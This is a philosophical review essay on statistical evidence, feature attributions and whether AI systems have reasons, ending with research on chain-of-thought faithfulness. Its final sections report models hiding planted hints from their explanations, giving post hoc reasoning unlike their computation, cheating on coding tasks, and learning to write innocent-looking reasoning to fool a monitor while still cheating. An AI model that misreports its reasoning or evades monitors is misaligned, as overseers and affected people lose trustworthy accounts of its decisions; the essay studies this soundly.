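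| Salience | Not draw attention to the chance that he paid | The figure itself is a reminder that 100 people paid | Depends on how someone presents the evidence |

DNA evidence is the most awkward case for the theory of normic support. Sometimes the only evidence against a suspect is a match with a sample in a database, and Ross gives an example where the chance of error is one in ten million. The theory seems to reject such evidence because a match can happen by coincidence, and a coincidence needs no special explanation. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* argues that statistical evidence from software may sometimes provide normic support in such cases.

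Some philosophers think courts should sometimes rely on statistics. David Enoch and others argue that parents would choose for their children a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people over one whose evidence meets the philosophers' standards. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, adds that refusing to act on statistics can be a serious injustice to the person harmed. For instance, someone injured by a drug that several companies sold may be unable to show which company made the pills they took.

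### From verdicts to loans

Holm argues that a bank which relies only on an algorithm is in the same position as a court with only the ticket count. A bank should lend to people who merit a loan, so it needs a justified belief that the applicant merits one. A score gives only the share of similar people who repaid, which doesn't justify a belief about this applicant. Holm supports the comparison with a case from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Someone's phone has disappeared from a room that held only Jake and Barbara, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The probability that Jake took it is about 91%, but it would be wrong to blame him on that basis.

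The weakest step is the claim that the bank must believe something about the applicant's merit. Blaming Jake means treating him as a thief, but a lender that refuses a loan may only be judging that the risk is too high. It can also limit its risk in ways that a court cannot, for example by offering a smaller loan. Holm replies that such decisions express a judgement about what people merit, which seems right for parole or a school place but less clearly so for a commercial loan.

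Holm also treats too many kinds of evidence as purely statistical. One of his examples is an algorithm that looks for a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease changes the retina, so if the patient had been healthy, the photograph would probably have looked different. That makes the photograph more like the eyewitness than the ticket count. Late payments fall in between, because a more reliable borrower would probably have had a better record. An applicant's age, however, would be the same whether or not they were going to repay. The important distinction may therefore be between kinds of feature, and a loan officer who relied on age would be open to the same objection as an algorithm.

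Holm finds it hard to accept that hospitals should give up automated eye screening. He treats the weakness of statistical evidence as one consideration that greater accuracy or efficiency can outweigh.

Another approach starts from the idea that people have a right to be treated as individuals, which courts take seriously. In his address *Lessons in mathematics*, Niall (2025), the Chief Justice of Victoria, Australia, describes the state's system as "one of individualised justice". Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that this can't just mean tailoring decisions to each person, since an algorithm with many features does that better than broad sentencing categories. She suggests that anyone who intends to harm a person needs confidence that is resilient as well as high, meaning that little new information could bring it below the required level. The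 case against John isn't resilient, because finding a ticket stub in his pocket would destroy it.

Jorgensen argues that the law may use statistical predictions only if people can know which features count and can deliberately avoid them. Any burdens they can't avoid must also be shared fairly or outweighed by benefits to the people who bear them. Otherwise, in her view, some people are burdened because of what others like them have done. She wrote about policing and punishment, but there is a clear parallel in lending. Most borrowers can avoid paying late if they know it counts against them, but nobody can choose their age.

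A correlation can thus justify a belief about how likely something is without justifying every decision based on that belief. The organisers of the rodeo may reasonably be 90% confident that John didn't pay, and may use the same figures to decide to hire more guards next year. They need more than these figures to hold him liable, because that would treat him as someone who didn't pay, and the figures would be almost the same if he had.

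### Whether reliability is enough

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons for it. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* with two bird-watchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert has seen thousands of birds. Under reliabilism, only the expert's belief is justified, even if the expert can say little more than "I know my birds".

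Smart and colleagues think people already take this attitude to machine learning. A network trained on millions of photographs may identify birds more reliably than the expert does. If so, anyone who uses it is justified in believing its answer. Smart and colleagues accept that models "lack reasons in the strict sense for their output". If reliabilism is correct, the user's belief can still be justified without such reasons, even if nobody can follow the network's working.

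But a process is reliable only under certain conditions. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light, but oil polarises light even more strongly, so they also land in pools of oil and get stuck. The rule that orange things are basketballs was right every time on the original images and half the time on the new ones, so its reliability depends on which images it is used on. Anyone who wants to rely on a model has to know whether their case resembles those it was tested on. Smart and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep checking that a model still fits the population it serves, which they can do without explaining each output.

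Smart and colleagues argue that decisions with serious moral consequences need a further kind of justification, in which the person affected can contest the decision and someone is answerable for it. A prisoner can't tell a risk model about extenuating circumstances that it has no way to take into account, and a model can't be held responsible for an unjust sentence. They conclude that institutions should add human procedures to such models for contesting decisions and holding someone responsible.

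This objection applies to readable models too, although Smart and colleagues direct it at black boxes. Suppose the refused applicant made their one late payment because they were in hospital, and they have since recovered. The payment is much weaker evidence that they will default, but the loan formula still subtracts 0.8, and the lender still refuses them. The applicant can see which term to dispute, but also needs someone at the lender with the authority to hear the explanation and overrule the score.

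## Whether explanation methods state a model's reasons

A feature attribution reports how much each input moved a model's score, but people often read it as a list of the model's reasons. If a lender tells a refused applicant that a late payment counted for −0.4, the applicant may suppose that the model held the payment against them, as a loan officer would. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses whether explanations of AI should follow the pattern of people's motivating reasons or of their merely explanatory ones. An attribution reports an explanatory reason, and philosophers disagree about whether it can also report a motivating one.

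### Explaining a model by its beliefs and aims

Rudin and others object that post hoc explanations are incomplete and often unfaithful. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, replies that this often doesn't matter if the purpose is to judge whether a decision was justified. He argues that an explanation for that purpose usually only needs to describe the decision in terms of beliefs and aims, and to help people predict what the system will do.

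The first feature comes from Dennett's intentional stance, in which people treat something as a rational agent. His favourite example is a chess computer. Someone who assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to play one of the best four or so. Nobody could predict the move by calculating the flow of electrons, and working through the code would take far too long. The assumptions about rules and winning also explain the move afterwards. If the computer moved its knight because that was the strongest move available, anyone who knows chess can judge whether the choice was good.

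Zerilli thinks something in a network can play the part that beliefs play when people interpret each other, though he doesn't claim that networks literally have beliefs. In a network that scores prisoners for parole, the "beliefs" would be the facts about the prisoner and the generalisations that the network has learned. One generalisation might be that anyone over 21 whose offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high-risk. If that were the only one, people could easily predict that an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7 would count as low-risk. They could also challenge a bad belief. If the network associated high risk with Hispanic heritage and having a sibling convicted for union picketing, a prisoner could use this to contest the legality of the score.

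The second feature is the tracking condition, which requires an explanation to let people predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance, including on new inputs. Zerilli argues that nobody can call a decision justified without knowing which factors produced it, and that a list of factors is correct only if the same factors would produce the same result again. Prediction alone is not enough, because someone could simulate a system perfectly without understanding why it behaves as it does.

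The condition rules out some very short explanations. If the lender says only that it refused the applicant because of a late payment, this wrongly suggests that the model refuses everyone with a late payment and approves everyone else. The model would approve someone with one late payment, an income of 60 thousand and a debt ratio of 20% (a score of 0.6), and refuse someone with no late payments, an income of 30 thousand and a debt ratio of 30% (a score of −0.3). The two Shapley values of 0.5 that describe both the AND model and the EITHER model are ruled out too, because nobody can use them to predict what happens to an applicant who meets only one of the conditions.

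It is less clear how accurate the predictions have to be. Zerilli wants them to be at least as accurate as predictions based on the reasons human officials give, but he admits this may be impossible to measure. In the simulation tests with students, only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly improved predictions. Many of the methods he defends might therefore fail to meet his condition with ordinary users.

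### Snow, wolves and race

Zerilli's best example is a network that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the network relied on snow in the background, which was common in the training photographs of wolves. Zerilli restates this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows that snow isn't part of being a wolf can then dismiss the classification as unjustified, without learning anything else about the network.

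The example supports Zerilli's claim about what people need to judge a decision, but it also suggests that talking about a model's beliefs adds little. Assuming that a chess computer is rational helps people predict its moves, because they can work out good moves from the rules and the goal of winning. By contrast, people first have to discover the wolf network's rule about snow, and they can then predict its output without assuming that the network is rational. Zerilli concedes that the desires of such networks are "somewhat trivial", since a risk model's only aim is to assign risk scores. He also accepts that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs can be just as good if it is brief and predicts accurately.

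A harder case, like that of COMPAS, is an explanation that cites race when the model uses only age and criminal history. Zerilli says that such an explanation would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores, since it would reveal that race is correlated with those features. However, it would give the wrong answer to someone asking whether the model used race, which people often need to know to judge whether the decision was justified. A stricter tracking condition would solve this by also requiring people to predict what happens when only the person's race changes. The explanation would then fail, because people relying on it would expect the score to change, but it would stay the same.

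### When a deeper explanation is needed

Zerilli thinks people sometimes need to know how a system works inside, such as when they can't use an explanation to predict the system's behavior reliably. Engineers also need more detail to repair or improve a system. He suggests that people should expect deeper explanations of simpler systems, because what those systems do is less like making a decision. By that rule, a lender that uses the three-feature loan model should disclose the whole formula.

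In other cases people know what a system relied on but can't tell whether that was a good reason for its output. The pneumonia model lowered its risk estimate for asthmatics, and doctors could judge this only after learning that these patients had received intensive care. Sometimes nobody knows why a correlation holds, so even a full account of the system won't settle whether its advice is justified. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to reject such a finding merely because it is counterintuitive.

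Other writers support parts of his position. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) considers whether an AI system in a complex environment can perform well and also have an explanation that is both understandable to people and completely faithful to its behaviour. It concludes that in many cases people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the behaviour that matters for the application. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that explanation methods can provide public reasons that justify the outputs of opaque systems used in science. He points out that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even when people do all the work, because inductive reasoning can always go wrong.

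Neither argument shows that the reasons belong to the system. Zerilli also argues that machines doing a human job should meet only human standards of explanation. But Peters objects elsewhere that people, unlike explanation systems, tend to regulate themselves to fit the reasons they give.

### Herbert and April

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the need to hold someone responsible. Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a management job. If Herbert rejects April because of her race and gender, she can blame him. If a fully automated system ranks her last on the same basis, perhaps nobody rejected her. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

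Baum and colleagues want to close the gap partly because people who can be blamed have a motive to be careful. They also think April should be able to demand an apology or amends from someone, unlike the victim of a natural disaster. Blaming the developers or the company that bought the system often won't work, because many people contributed to the system, perhaps none could have foreseen this output, and it may be the least biased system anyone could build. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make the final decision, except where the stakes are very low, as with film recommendations, or where there is no time to hand over control.

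But Herbert can be responsible only for what he can know he is doing. Someone who switches on a light and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Likewise, if Herbert follows a biased system that a trustworthy organisation has certified, he knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her. He would know if he saw an explanation that cited her race, and one that cited her college, hobbies and postcode might make him suspicious enough to check how the system rates similar candidates.

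Herbert's position is even worse when his choice differs from the system's. Suppose he puts April in his top three because she has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale, a foreign language and work experience abroad, but the system doesn't. The system might be biased or faulty. Or it might have found that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would be a good reason to prefer someone else. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which is true, so either choice is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for wronging April if he follows the system, or for harming the company if he doesn't.

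Herbert could go by the system's track record. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes helps, but his own record may be just as good, and it is hard to measure how often anyone has picked the best applicant. They also argue that an unexplained system is pointless when it agrees with Herbert, since he would have made the same decision anyway. This goes too far, because independent agreement can give him good reason to be more confident. April might also reasonably blame Herbert for knowingly letting a system he can't question decide her application. The argument supports giving Herbert explanations better than it proves that he is blameless without them.

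### What Herbert would need to be told

To resolve the disagreement, Herbert has to find its source. He and the system may have different facts, such as how long April has worked, or they may treat the same facts differently. In another version, April got into Yale because her mother paid a bribe. The system no longer counts Yale in April's favour, and it counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor character. Herbert also stops counting the degree, but he is unscrupulous and thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company.

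A counterfactual explanation would be that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert can't tell from this whether the bribe counted against her, cancelled the value of the degree, or did both. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to distinguish reasons from facts that strengthen, weaken or cancel them, and to include how strong each reason is.

Ordinary attributions don't state a model's reasons. Suppose a hiring system adds 1 point each for good grades, a foreign language and work abroad, but subtracts 5 from anyone with all three, because past hires with all three left early. April has all three and scores −2, while someone with none of them scores 0. The three features play identical roles, so each gets a Shapley value of about −0.67. Herbert would conclude that the system counts foreign languages against applicants. But a language alone would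 have earned April a point, and it hurts her only because she also has the other two strengths. Baum and colleagues accept that methods such as LIME are only a starting point. They propose building a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations in similar cases and to which people can properly attribute reasons.

They also have to explain how a system can have reasons. In their functional account, a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining an output, and the system doesn't need to be aware of that information. A system "reasons" if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when given certain premises. They focus on motivating reasons because a system can rely on false information, and false information can't be a normative reason.

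For Baum and colleagues, an explanation ideally cites the information that actually contributed to a recommendation. But they allow that some systems may have no reasoning process to uncover, in which case people can construct an explanation by interpreting the system's behaviour from outside. Such an explanation might help Herbert, but it is less clear that the reasons in it would be the system's own.

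### Graff's dilemma

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that both Zerilli and Baum and colleagues are mistaken. The argument runs as follows:

1. Stating a model's reasons means giving a reason explanation, which cites considerations that the decider took to count in favour of the decision.
2. There are two main families of views about such explanations, one causal or dispositional and the other interpretative.
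3. On the first, the decider's causal or dispositional states must ground the attitude of taking something to count in favour. It is unclear how the states of a black-box model could do this.
4. On the second, the explanation must show the decision in a positive light from the decider's perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to answer further normative questions about the decider accurately, and the decider must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.
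5. So explanation methods don't give reason explanations on either kind of view.

Graff concludes that these methods' outputs are better understood as other types of explanation, such as causal ones. Calling these outputs reasons could give users false expectations and lead them to rely too much on a model.

The loan model shows why the third premise is plausible. The model has a stable disposition to give a lower score when the third number in its input is higher. It would do the same calculation if the lender had mislabelled the column and the number stood for something else. The fact that the lender put late payments in that column during training might settle what the number represents, but not whether anything in the model treats late payments as a ground for refusal. Although it is unclear how a model could have such an attitude, it may still be possible, and a better theory of these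 attitudes might identify them in some networks.

Follow-up questions are the easiest way to see the fourth premise. If a loan officer cites a late payment and is asked why it matters, she might answer that it suggests the applicant is short of money. Asked why she cares about that, she can say that the bank would lose money if the applicant defaulted. When the same questions are asked about the model, facts about earlier borrowers answer the first and the lender's concerns answer the second, so no one needs to mention a concern of the model's.

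The second premise allows for other theories of what giving a reason is. The obvious alternative is Brandom's, which holds that giving a reason means taking on commitments and defending them. By that standard, an attribution is even further from giving a reason.

Graff's dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), allows that machines can weigh considerations in a formal sense. It describes a logic in which each reason has a numerical strength, and sketches how a computer could learn these strengths through the kind of training used for neural networks. It also allows that systems may respond suitably to moral considerations in limited domains. But it argues that present systems have no moral reasons, because they don't share a human "form of life", an idea taken from Wittgenstein.

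Babic and colleagues also deny that LIME and SHAP provide motivating reasons. They add that these methods don't provide good normative reasons either, because approximating a model doesn't show what is morally relevant. They reject Dennett's stance here, arguing that mechanical explanations can't give rise to beliefs, desires or rationality. This is a weak reply to Zerilli, who attributes beliefs because doing so helps people predict a system, and makes no claim about the system's inner workings. Logins (2025), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, reverses Graff's recommendation and suggests that explanation methods could improve by moving from causal explanation towards explanation by reasons.

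### Replies to Graff

Zerilli's best reply is that he can give up the word "reasons" and keep his conclusion. His main claim is about what people need in order to judge a decision. A causal explanation meets that need if it is brief and predicts accurately, and he already accepts explanations that don't mention beliefs. Graff's dilemma doesn't show that someone needs the wolf network's motivating reasons to see that snow is a bad basis for its answer. But with this reply, Zerilli would concede that the methods don't literally state a model's reasons.

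Baum and colleagues could make a similar reply about responsibility. Herbert needs to know which facts affected the recommendation, how strongly, and how they interacted, and he can then decide for himself whether those facts favour rejecting April. Describing the information as causal might even help. If Herbert reads that "people with these strengths left early in the past", he knows what to check, but if he reads that "the system's reason was her foreign language", he may imagine a judgement behind it.

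*The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends the stronger claim that it can be right to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. The argument starts from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well. Eva Schmidt presented it in March 2026 at Utrecht University's workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, and described such explanations as potentially faithful, "not mere convenient fictions". The talk's abstract does not mention Graff, but its claim contradicts the view that reasons are only a useful way of speaking.

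The 2022 paper suggests how the argument might continue. A hiring system that works well responds to facts that really favour hiring someone, across many different applicants, so its success isn't luck. Experienced people also respond to such facts without consciously thinking of them as reasons. If Graff required conscious reflection, many expert human decisions would have no motivating reasons either. This is the strongest argument for the functional account, because critics would need to explain what an unreflective expert has that a reliable system lacks.

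One answer is that the expert can usually recognise the consideration as a ground when someone points it out, and can stop relying on it when someone shows that it doesn't apply. Working well is also not enough, since a barometer works well but has no reasons of its own. A stable disposition can also be of the wrong kind. If the nervous loan officer's finger slipped every time she saw a large debt, she would reliably refuse people with large debts without ever treating debt as a ground for refusal. Defenders of the functional account need to explain how a model differs from her. They might point to systems in which one fact can cancel the force of another, as the bribe cancelled the value of the Yale degree. Some networks may behave like this, but the loan model can't, because each late payment subtracts 0.8 whatever the other features are.

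### Four tests on one attribution

The refused applicant's SHAP attribution for late payments was −0.4. The consideration it cites is that the applicant has made one late payment.

| Test | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does it favour the output? | Yes, for a belief in higher risk | Late payments are evidence of default, but the attribution doesn't show this |
| Did it produce the output? | Yes | Without it, the score would have been 0.1 and the lender would have approved the loan |
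| Did the decider take it as favouring the output? | Depends on the theory | Yes on a thin functional account; no if this requires a normative attitude or recognisable concerns |
| Can the decider answer a challenge to it? | No | The model can't consider an explanation for the late payment or defend the weight it gives it |

The first result depends on knowledge from outside the attribution. SHAP would calculate −0.4 in the same way if the feature were the applicant's shoe size and the model gave it the same weight. The second result is certain only because the loan formula is visible. With a black box, the lender would have to rerun the model without the late payment, because an attribution can credit a feature the model never used.

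The third result determines whether the late payment was the model's motivating reason. The functional account makes this test easy to pass because it requires only that the payment played the right causal role, but it must then exclude the case of the nervous officer. Until it can, Graff's conclusion is better supported, and the attribution is best read as a causal explanation of the score.

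## Language models that state their reasons in words

When Lipton wrote in 2018 that predictive models could not reason, he had in mind models that returned a label or a score. Language models return text, which can contain an argument. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computing that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It is now hard to maintain that such systems can't reason at all. Whether the reasons they state are the ones that produced their answers is a separate question.

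### What a machine-checked proof establishes

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much the output tends to change when that bit is flipped. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the conjecture says that if the output varies enough across inputs, at least one bit has an influence that shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of d. It follows that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

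According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the company Physical Superintelligence ran its research system on an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof of a mathematical conjecture on the third day. The system then improved the proof twice. Every version passed Lean, a program that checks whether each step in a proof follows from the earlier ones. The mathematician Jim Halverson also checked the proof, and the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied its formal version in Lean. Four researchers who had proved a special case of the conjecture began preparing a shorter account for other mathematicians.

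A proof gives anyone who accepts its premises a conclusive normative reason to believe its conclusion, but it need not record how anyone found the proof. The two improved versions justify the theorem as well as the first one did, but the system already had a proof when it wrote them, so neither can be a record of how it first proved the theorem. Human mathematicians also leave false starts out of what they publish.

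A justification can also provide little understanding. Later the same month, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading the proof at one line a second, without sleep, would take about 200 days. Lean's check is an excellent reason to believe the theorem, but a person who wants to know why it is true needs a shorter explanation.

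When a language model gives a late payment as its reason for refusing someone a loan, people have to judge for themselves whether that reason is good enough, because no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof. They usually also want to know whether the stated reason had anything to do with the refusal.

### How a chain of thought can misreport

A language model that writes a chain of thought produces intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 30 cm. These steps justify the answer regardless of who wrote them, but they are the model's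 motivating reasons only if they also led it to that answer.

Suppose someone adds the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" to the question. The model may copy that line into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the sum came from. A reader would think the model had made a mistake in addition.

Barez and colleagues list four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation:

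- **Causal relevance.** Each step must make a difference. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer must depend on the stated reasoning, and not on some other factor that the reasoning merely covers up.
- **Completeness.** The text must disclose every factor that was critical to the answer, though it need not describe every internal calculation.
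- **Soundness.** The steps must meet the relevant standards of good reasoning, such as logic or law.

The first three conditions state what it takes to pass the test of production. Soundness is different, because a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning faithfully. Barez and colleagues concede for this reason that soundness is not strictly required, but then call the four conditions jointly necessary. It seems better to treat soundness as a condition on justification.

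Researchers can test the other conditions by changing the text and running the model again. For example, a language model might read the refused applicant's file along with a note from the branch manager, who says she would turn this one down. The model writes that the late payment suggests money trouble and recommends a refusal. If a researcher deletes the note and the model then recommends approval, its stated reasoning was incomplete. The late payment may still have mattered, because the model might have needed both the payment and the note to recommend a refusal. To find out, the researcher would also have to test the model without the late payment.

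### Planted hints

Most of the evidence comes from experiments like one that Miles Turpin and others ran in 2023. They reordered the answers to multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had chosen.

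Newer models trained to reason at length have a similar problem. In 2025 Yanda Chen and others added six kinds of hints, including plain statements of an answer, to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is candid.

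*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, and the share of these in which the model disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a recent DeepSeek model. A model's training method predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did. Disclosure was lowest for consistency hints, at 35.5%, and sycophancy hints, at 53.9%. The branch manager's note would be a sycophancy hint, since it encourages the model to agree with someone.

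In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' working notes mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of their final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and leave it out of their final answers on purpose. A keyword count can't show that, because a model can mention a hint without treating it as a reason for its answer. The count does show that an applicant who receives only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint than an auditor who can read the notes.

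### Answers reached by another route

A planted hint shows what an explanation leaves out, but researchers have to look inside the network to see what the model did instead. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and others traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table, with a component for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while other components calculated more exactly. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

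The school method correctly justifies the answer 95, but the model did not use it to get there. Similarly, a loan officer who rejected an applicant out of dislike might cite the applicant's debts. The model also wrote this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation could not have produced the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes first and could help produce it.

Lindsey and others also found a case where a model wrote its reasoning before its answer, and the reasoning was still misleading. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the hinted answer.

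A model's written reasoning sometimes contains an error that doesn't affect its answer. A model may write that a triangle's third side is 16 cm, then use 13 in the next step without comment and get the right perimeter. Following the written steps would give the wrong answer, so the model must have obtained the 13 in some other way. Tamera Lanham and others deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12.

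Barez and colleagues think such gaps are hard to avoid. A network processes information along many paths at once. To work out that 24 ÷ 3 is 8, it might retrieve a memorised answer, match the numbers to a multiplication table and carry out the division in parallel. One line of text can describe only one of these paths, and if researchers block one, another can often take over. Their evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models.

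Many researchers rely on chains of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of what the model had computed. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### The case for trusting the text more

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have cautioned that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful models are. One reason is that an incomplete explanation can still be true. Suppose the language model refuses the applicant partly because of the late payment and partly because of the manager's note, but cites only the late payment. That reason is real, but a hint test would count the whole explanation as a failure.

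The measurements are also unstable. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave disclosure rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. In another experiment, James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while Chen and others had measured 39%. On 445 logic puzzles, the same model disclosed 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. No single figure can therefore describe how faithful a model is. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous when people rely on the text, which is true but doesn't establish how much unfaithfulness there is.

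The more important objection is that whether a model needs its written reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, but on a problem with many steps, it may be able to reach the answer only by writing intermediate results and using them. The text is then part of the computation. Bowen Baker and others found that chains of thought revealed when models were cheating on real programming tasks, because the cheating required planning and the plans appeared in the text. Barez and colleagues accept that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

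A model may answer better after writing out reasoning steps even if the content of those steps doesn't matter. In some experiments, models solved more problems when they could produce strings of dots before answering, apparently because the extra symbols allowed more computation. Models trained on corrupted reasoning steps have sometimes done about as well as those trained on correct ones. To find out whether a step affected the answer, researchers have to change that step and see whether the answer changes.

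Studies also disagree on whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers. Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and others reported in 2024 that people who used a model's explanation to predict its answers to altered questions were often wrong, but a later study found otherwise. Explanations that helped people make these predictions would be useful even if they were not strictly faithful. A lender, for example, could use them to find out which applicants a model would treat differently.

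People also misreport their reasons, but Barez and colleagues give training as one reason to hold models to a higher standard. Developers can accidentally train a model to state reasoning that differs from its actual reasoning, whereas nobody systematically trains people to do this. When Baker and others rewarded a model for chains of thought that looked innocent to a monitor, it learned to write innocent-looking text while continuing to cheat.

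### Supplying the fact that was missing

When a model rejects an option, it often names something the option lacks. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tests such reasons by supplying what was missing and asking the model again.

In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. Given short profiles of six candidates, it chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall* and gave as its reason that the profile did not mention the director's death. To supply the missing detail, Rastogi added a false statement to the profile that the director had died in 2010. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new statement.

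A switch like this might happen because any new sentence draws attention to a profile. So Rastogi also tried adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, in this case about a season of Chilean football, and the model kept its original choice. It also kept that choice when Rastogi added either sentence to the profile of a third film, which the model had never mentioned.

The largest run covered 1,264 items and six models. The table gives an odds ratio for each comparison. On 25 items in the first comparison, the model chose the rejected candidate after getting the missing fact but not after getting the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened on 7 items, so the odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after Rastogi corrected for twelve comparisons.

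| Comparison | Three models, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | 3.57* | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned candidate | 2.83 | 3.25 | 4.40* |
| Missing fact, at the rejected against an unmentioned candidate | 1.89 | 0.83 | 2.04* |
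| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected against an unmentioned candidate | 2.11 | 1.22 | 4.00* |

The first result supports the idea that the stated reason has some effect on the model's choice, and it holds when any one of the three models is removed. But the confidence interval is wide, from 1.54 to 8.26, and in more than nine items out of ten the two sentences had the same effect on whether the model chose the candidate. Rastogi had designed the experiment mainly to test the second comparison with the original three models, and that result was not significant (corrected p = 0.24). The comparison was significant with six candidates, but only because of one model.

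The strongest result, which has nothing to do with reasons, is that with six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when added to the rejected candidate's profile than when added elsewhere. The rejected candidate is usually the model's second choice, so perhaps any change to that profile is more likely to affect the decision. The relevant sentences also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones. Among the third of items where the two were closest in fluency, the first odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

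About 32% of the models' specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing. A false complaint can't justify a rejection, but it might still be the model's motivating reason, just as a debt recorded by mistake can be a loan officer's reason for refusing someone. The test can't show whether it was, because nobody can supply a fact that is already in the profile.

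Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original choice. Neither result of the test is conclusive. If a loan officer says she refused someone because of a late payment, and would still refuse them without it, she may have had another reason she did not mention. If she changes her mind, the new information may have swayed her for reasons unrelated to her first decision. The test is most useful for finding stated reasons that have no effect on decisions across many cases.

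Small errors in measurement can change the conclusions of such a study. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, an early version of Rastogi's software for reading the models' answers recorded a model's choice as the option it had just rejected. Using that version would have produced six significant results instead of four.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to train models to explain their answers faithfully. In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and says Jordan did it to be helpful. When they insert the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model instead says Jordan did it to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy.

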